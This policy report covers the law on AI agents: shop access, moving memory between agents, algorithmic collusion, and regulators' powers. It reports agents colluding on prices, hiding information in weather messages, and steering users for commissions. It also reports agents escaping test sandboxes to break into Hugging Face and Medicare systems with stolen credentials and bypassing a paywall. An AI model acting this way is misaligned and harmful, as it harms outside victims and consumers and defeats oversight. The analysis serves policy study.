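Competition law currently does little to help agents gain access to shops. A shop can usually decide whom it deals with. The WhatsApp orders concerned access that Meta had withdrawn, so their reasoning would not easily cover agents that a shop never admitted.

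British payments law offers a possible compromise. A bank must let an authorised payment app into an account when the customer asks, and can refuse only for well-evidenced reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. A similar rule for large shops would require agents to identify themselves and prevent the shop from blocking them merely because they skip its advertisements. The AI AGENT Act would bring the US closer to such a rule by requiring large platforms to admit registered agents.

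### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

A user who wants to leave a disloyal agent also has to replace the information it has gathered about her. After a year, that may include her shoe size, her children's allergies and which airline she refuses to fly with. A new agent without this information would probably serve her worse for a while, even if it was loyal.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to receive the personal data they provided to a company, in a format that software can read. Regulators interpret this to include data the company observed, such as a purchase history, but not the conclusions it drew. A user who switches agents could therefore take her messages and orders with her, but not necessarily the old agent's inference that she pays more for quiet rooms. Import tools that rely on the old agent's summary may transfer such inferences, but she can't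 easily check whether the agent left anything out.

An exported memory can also carry over the effects of steering. If the old agent kept booking the Crown because of the commission, the user's history will suggest that she likes the Crown. Even a loyal new agent might then book it again. To avoid this, the export would have to distinguish what the user asked for from what the agent chose for her, and ideally include the offers the agent rejected.

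Permissions are harder to move than memories. When a user connects her email account, the email provider gives access to one particular company's agent, and for security reasons another company's agent can't take over that access. She has to connect each account to the new agent, and unless she also cancels the old agent's access, both will be able to read her email. With a common format, she could at least transfer her instructions, such as "ask me before spending more than £50".

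Making it easier to switch agents has risks. A complete memory file would be very useful to a fraudster, and a disloyal new agent would learn the user's weaknesses from it immediately. People also may not switch even when it is easy. Since 2013, a British service has moved bank accounts, including their regular payments, to a new bank within seven working days, but people use it only about a million times a year. Someone who doesn't know that her agent is steering her has even less reason to switch.

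Users may find it easier to use several agents at once than to switch from one to another. Open protocols for agent shopping would help, since an agent from even a small supplier could then buy from many shops, and a user could try it for a single purchase. But a protocol only helps with shops that adopt it and let the agent in.

Protocols that make prices easy for buyers' agents to read also make them easy for competing sellers to watch. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each company could now see and match any discount its competitors offered.

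### When sellers' agents stop competing

Users can also lose out if shops let AI agents set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that companies including Delta and Virgin Atlantic are already adopting generative AI for this. The paper's experiments test whether such agents compete with each other.

Two agents, each working for a different firm, set prices over 300 rounds. Each could see the recent prices of both products, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not suggest cooperating or mention that its competitor was an AI system. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

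In the simplest version, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1's sales depend on its own price p₁ and its competitor's price p₂:

q₁ = 100 × exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] / {exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] + exp[(2 − p₂)/0.25] + 1}

The 1 at the end represents people who buy nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the two products seem to buyers. If it were smaller, more buyers would switch when one price rises. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92, sell 73 units instead of 94, and earn about 50% more.

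Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times for each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but the one about profitability led to much higher prices and brought total profits close to a monopolist's.

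The agents' notes help explain why. Some included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reran the experiment from an earlier point, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices for several rounds, which made undercutting less attractive. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

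*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. The agents in its experiment sold several products and chose how much of each to supply.

Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these experiments. A 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues, cited in the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), found that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. But some evidence of the risk also comes from real markets. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, their profit margins rose only if they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. That software was simpler than today's AI agents.

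Loyal buyers' agents could push prices down, because they compare offers more thoroughly than people do. If they made buyers more sensitive to price, so that the 0.25 in the formula fell to 0.1, the competitive price would drop from 1.47 to 1.20. But the most profitable price for the two firms together would drop only from 1.92 to 1.87. Collusion might be harder to sustain, because undercutting would win more customers, but buyers would gain very little if the firms still colluded.

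### High prices without an agreement

Competition law covers some of this well. Rivals who agree on prices break the law whether or not they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016, the CMA found that two companies selling posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had used pricing software to implement the agreement.

Competitors can also break the law by sharing confidential information through the same pricing tool, even if they never speak to each other. On 2 March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had done this through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing.

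The law is much harder to apply when each firm uses its own agent and the agents learn to keep prices high. The British ban covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. American law generally requires an agreement. Firms are allowed to watch their competitors' public prices and respond to them, which is all the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues did. Legislators can't simply ban such responses, because that would also stop a petrol station from matching a price cut across the road.

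The CMA accepts in its March 2026 post that the ban applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But it says it may be able to deal with coordinated prices through a market investigation, without proving that the firms had reached any understanding. It could, for example, limit how quickly sellers' agents may respond to each other, so that a shop that cut its prices would have time to win customers before the others followed. It could not use the investigation to punish firms for prices they had already charged.

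Regulating agents' instructions would be difficult, because neither prompt in the experiment mentioned collusion and an ordinary reminder about profit was enough to raise prices. The CMA advises companies to test how their agents respond to different wording and to consider explicitly telling them not to collude. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A company that ignores such warnings may look careless, but the authorities would still need to prove an agreement.

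Collusion between agents could be easier to prosecute but harder to detect if the agents communicate. In one experiment the CMA cites, agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather. The CMA is screening markets for signs of algorithmic collusion and offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. The rewards can help if employees know about a scheme, but there may be nobody to report it if the agents devised it themselves.

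### What competition can't fix

Competition tools suit problems that keep users from choosing, such as a dominant platform that shuts out rival agents or a supplier that makes it hard to leave. They can also address high prices, though this is difficult if no one has agreed to fix them. But if a regulator forced Amazon to admit every registered agent, disloyal agents would get in too, and users still could not tell which ones were loyal.

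Protecting users from hidden steering therefore requires consumer law, or a new duty of loyalty, even in a market with dozens of agents. The bans on misleading omissions and false promises apply however many competitors a supplier has, and even if users don't notice the steering.

Consumer law could also help competition work. Car buyers can compare fuel consumption because manufacturers must publish figures from a standard test. If legislators required suppliers to publish how often a commission changes their agent's choice, users could compare agents' loyalty in a similar way, and the CMA could treat a false figure as a misleading statement. The supplier charging £5 a month for the neutral agent could then give users evidence of its neutrality.

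## Where do these regulators' powers end and safety regulators' begin?

Published loyalty tests might help a user avoid an agent that books the wrong hotel, but they would not stop an agent from breaking into somebody else's computers. Several agents did this in 2026, and the victims were not their users. Preventing such incidents is the job of a safety regulator, a public body responsible for preventing dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Congress has not created one, so the FTC is trying to do part of the job with consumer law.

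### The FTC's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

Anthropic described similar incidents in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that an error in a cybersecurity test with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One of them, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic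 said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls this the first major American regulatory action since the incidents. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, a senior official said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies even before the attack on Hugging Face.

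On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC also plans to question METR, a nonprofit research group that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used to investigate incidents.

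The FTC has no general power over AI safety. It can act only if a company treated consumers deceptively or unfairly, and a break-in during a test does not obviously fit either description.

### Can a safety promise be deceptive?

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. An earlier demand to OpenAI also covered all the company's advertisements and public statements about the accuracy of its products, as well as its disclosures about their risks, according to FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*.

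A promise has to be specific before anyone can show that it is false. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague. "We test dangerous models without internet access" is a factual claim, and a badly configured test could make it false even if nobody at the company noticed.

The promise also has to matter to consumers. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception presumes that safety claims do, but it mainly addressed products that might hurt the people who bought them. An AI company could reply that people subscribe to a chatbot for help with their emails, not because of how the company contains its research models.

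The Volkswagen case suggests that consumer regulators can act on a wider harm when a company has misled its customers about it. The FTC sued Volkswagen in 2016 for advertising "clean diesel" cars that produced illegal levels of pollution, and obtained a settlement worth up to $10 billion to the owners. The fumes harmed everyone who breathed them, but the owners had a claim because they had paid for a cleaner car than they got. Some people may likewise choose an AI company for its reputation for caution. That would make a company that talks a lot about safety more exposed to such claims than one that rarely mentions it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic has told investors its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

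A deception case is easier when the users themselves are at risk. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Like the supplier of a shopping agent, an AI developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. California has partly closed this loophole. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A company that ignores its own framework could face a case from California's attorney general, and perhaps another from the FTC.

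### Does harm to outsiders count?

The FTC could also challenge dangerous testing as unfair, but it would have to show that the testing caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Those consumers don't have to be the company's customers. The FTC has sued data brokers and a company that sold apps for spying on other people's phones over harm to people who had bought nothing from them. It also treats small businesses as consumers in some cases.

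Proving a substantial injury would be harder, because many of the known incidents did little measurable damage. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without permission and collected voter counts for Georgia that were already public. People worry more about what a more capable agent might do than about the damage so far.

The FTC tried to use its unfairness power against an unlikely but serious harm in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records. In 2016, it argued that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if the probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this argument when it suspended the FTC's order, because it did not think "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. The same court struck down the order in 2018 for a different reason. The order told LabMD to run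 a reasonable security programme without saying which practices it had to stop.

Both rulings would cause problems in a case about AI agents. Suppose that a way of testing agents has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, which would justify expensive precautions, but a court might not consider the damage likely. An order to "test agents safely" could also be too vague to enforce, so the FTC would have to list specific precautions that might soon be out of date.

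The CMA's powers are narrower still. It could act on misleading safety claims to customers, but it would struggle to act on a break-in, because the main British test concerns consumers' decisions and the victim has not made one.

A private lawsuit is testing another route. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law, such as the state's hacking statute, as an unlawful business practice. LASST was not the victim of the attack, but it says that responding to it diverted staff and money from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted this type of harm in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association.

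The group suing OpenAI wants a court order that stops the company from letting its agents enter other people's computers without authorisation. A recent California law prevents OpenAI from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the investigation could produce

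The FTC can compel documents and testimony that a voluntary safety institute could only ask for. If it finds a violation, the most likely result is a settlement, which could require the company to isolate its tests, report incidents and pay an outside assessor to check its precautions, as many of the FTC's data security settlements have done. The agency has sometimes gone further. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Curi reports that Anthropic expects that the current investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

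The FTC can't require companies to get its approval before they train or release a model. Its weak power to impose fines also limits it here, and an industry-wide rule would probably take years.

The investigation also depends on politics, because the president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. But according to Walker, he has also accused AI companies of frightening Americans so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" around the leading firms. He co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix the problem. About a week earlier, the White House had accepted voluntary standards from the industry.

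An investigation may also make companies less willing to disclose their mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of these incidents themselves and then received subpoenas. American aviation deals with this problem by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect safety reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A safety regulator for AI could offer developers a similar arrangement, but the FTC both investigates and prosecutes.

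### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU has a safety law, the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI outright. One of the bans deals with manipulation. An authority has to show that:

- the AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
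- the person makes a decision that she would not have made otherwise;
- the decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it has the same threshold of significant harm. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

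The threshold excludes most of the steering that consumer regulators worry about. If the agent in the York example persuaded its user to book a slightly noisier hotel, the harm would not be significant. An agent that used a man's anxiety about money to sell him a ruinous loan could well break the law. Cases in between are harder to judge. The Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate, so an authority could add up a user's losses over several years. But if steering costs a user £120 a year, the total after five years is £600, which might still not be significant. The preamble also says that ordinary advertising which complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation.

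National authorities enforce the bans in most cases, but the European Commission's AI Office can supervise an AI system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. This rule probably covers Muse and Dots, so the AI Office could investigate them for seriously harmful manipulation. National consumer authorities would handle a case about a secret commission.

### The AI Office's other powers

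The AI Office also supervises the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to a medicines regulator's than the CMA's or the FTC's are, although developers still don't need a licence.

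A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that they must always consider, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the code covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it would not help the guest in York. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though it still has to follow the Act.

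### Testing in the UK and reporting in the US

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and try to get around their safeguards. Companies often give it access to models before releasing them. But no statute gives it the power to demand a model, block a release or fine a developer.

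Companies may speak more openly to researchers who can't punish them, and the institute can change its tests without waiting for Parliament. But a company can refuse to be tested, as Meta did when the FCA offered to test Muse.

Campaigners want a UK AI bill that would place duties on companies and guarantee an independent oversight body. Ten signatories asked the prime minister for one on 1 December in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Their main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. A body built around these concerns might have little role in dealing with an agent that escapes from a test.

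In the US, states have moved ahead of Congress. The strictest duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

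New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

These laws mainly cover very large disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into another company's servers without triggering California's duty to report.

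### Who is responsible for what

The table shows which public bodies could deal with six kinds of harm from AI agents. Bold type marks the gaps.

| Harm | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commission | CMA | National consumer authorities | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Manipulative persuasion | CMA, if it misleads or pressures people; otherwise **nobody** | Consumer authorities; AI Act authorities if the harm is significant | FTC and state attorneys general, if deceptive or unfair; otherwise **nobody** |
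| Unauthorised purchase | FCA for payments, CMA for the supplier's terms | National financial and consumer authorities | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and FTC |
| Data leak | ICO | National data protection authorities | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Break-in to a third party's system | Police, if a person intended it; ICO, if it exposes personal data; otherwise **nobody** | Police; AI Office for the most powerful models | FBI, if a person intended it; the FTC is testing its powers |
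| Dangerous model kept in-house | **Nobody** | AI Office, if the developer plans to offer it in the EU; otherwise largely **nobody** | California receives risk summaries; **no regulator** can stop its use |

A problem can remain unsolved even when a regulator is responsible for it, as with unauthorised purchases. In the UK and the EU, a bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. But if she gave her agent a card and told it to buy one kettle, and it bought three, the bank may say that she authorised the agent. American debit card rules do not count a payment as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave her card, until she tells the bank to stop such payments. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The supplier's terms may then decide who pays for the extra kettles.

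Criminal law leaves a similar gap when an agent breaks into a computer. A person commits the main British offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. If engineers gave an agent a harmless task and the agent hacked a server to complete it, perhaps nobody intended the access. The victim could still sue for its losses, but only after the damage was done.

Product liability could help some victims, since the maker of a defective product often has to pay even if it was not careless. Anthropic's prospectus says it is still an open question whether the law will treat AI systems as products or services, as Almazora notes. EU member states will have to treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under the new rules, so a company like Hugging Face could not.

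The last row may be the most worrying, because the most capable models are often the ones a company has not released. Consumer law hardly applies to a model that consumers cannot use. Florida's attorney general has tried to get around this limit by asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A judge deciding that request would have far less technical help than a safety regulator.

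### The Medicare breach

The victim of an AI agent can be a government, as happened in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the company apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

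Australia's strong consumer regulator, the ACCC, would not have helped much because nobody had bought anything from OpenAI or relied on its advertising. Data protection law would not have helped much either if the agent took only statistics, which don't identify anyone.

On 10 November, the Australian government said it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and maintain security controls throughout development (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). These duties could apply before a model has any customers.

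The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The UK's Bribery Act already works similarly for companies whose staff pay bribes. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, which would close much of the gap in criminal law.

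The plan has weaknesses. The government has not said how large the penalties would be. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the government will find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. Enforcing the rules against a company based in California could also be difficult, though Australia could threaten to keep the company out of the Australian market.

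In the UK, the ICO made its own enquiries in October 2026. It is better equipped than the CMA for such incidents. It can demand information, inspect a company's systems and fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also protect people who have never been the company's customers.

But the ICO can act only if the incident involves personal data. It would have had a reason to look at the Anthropic model that viewed one person's details, but hardly any reason to look at an agent that stole a company's source code or shut down a factory. Data protection law also generally requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach. That organisation may not know that an agent was in its systems, while the agent's developer does. Australia's proposed duty to report would fall on the developer, which seems more sensible.

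### May AI companies agree to slow down?

Competition law may also hinder safety. A company is free to slow development on its own. In September, OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had performed poorly in safety tests. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft, but it also warned investors that such pauses could help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does.

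An agreement between competitors to delay product releases could be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

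The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that showing competitors behaved alike is not enough. Still, public statements can be risky. In 2006, the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, because its chief executive had told the firm's only rival, on a call with investors, how they could end a price war. An AI executive who announces that his company will pause if its competitors do is making a somewhat similar offer, though for a very different reason.

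American law gives that reason little weight. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, since Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. British and EU law are more flexible, and allow an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits that consumers share and the restriction is necessary to achieve them. The companies have to prove this, which would be difficult for a slowdown whose main benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never happen.

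Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of competitors who agree on the pace of technology. In 1969, American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pact between AI companies could likewise delay safety research, or protect the leading companies from start-ups.

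Sharing safety information carries much less risk under competition law. If one company tells another how its agent escaped from a test, neither has agreed to raise prices or delay a product. The FTC and the Justice Department took this view of cyber threats in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break the law. The risk grows when the companies' engineers also discuss release dates or how much computing power their companies plan to use.

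A promise from the FTC not to sue would not fully protect the companies, because customers could still sue for three times their losses. White House support for voluntary standards doesn't protect them either. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their efforts, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Only Congress could grant a full exemption.

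In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety agreements but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could outlast the need for it or cover agreements that have little to do with safety, whereas an agency can revise guidance fairly quickly.

In 2023, the CMA issued such guidance for the environment, explaining which agreements between competitors on matters such as carbon emissions were unlikely to break competition law. It also invited companies to discuss their plans with it, and said it would not fine those that did so openly if it raised no concerns. It could do the same for AI safety without a new law.

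Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share incident reports and testing methods, but it would be a weak basis for a joint slowdown, which would affect every customer and could cost the companies billions in lawsuits. A law ordering them all to slow down would be much safer, because obeying a statute is not an agreement with competitors. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law, even if it would benefit them at the expense of smaller rivals.
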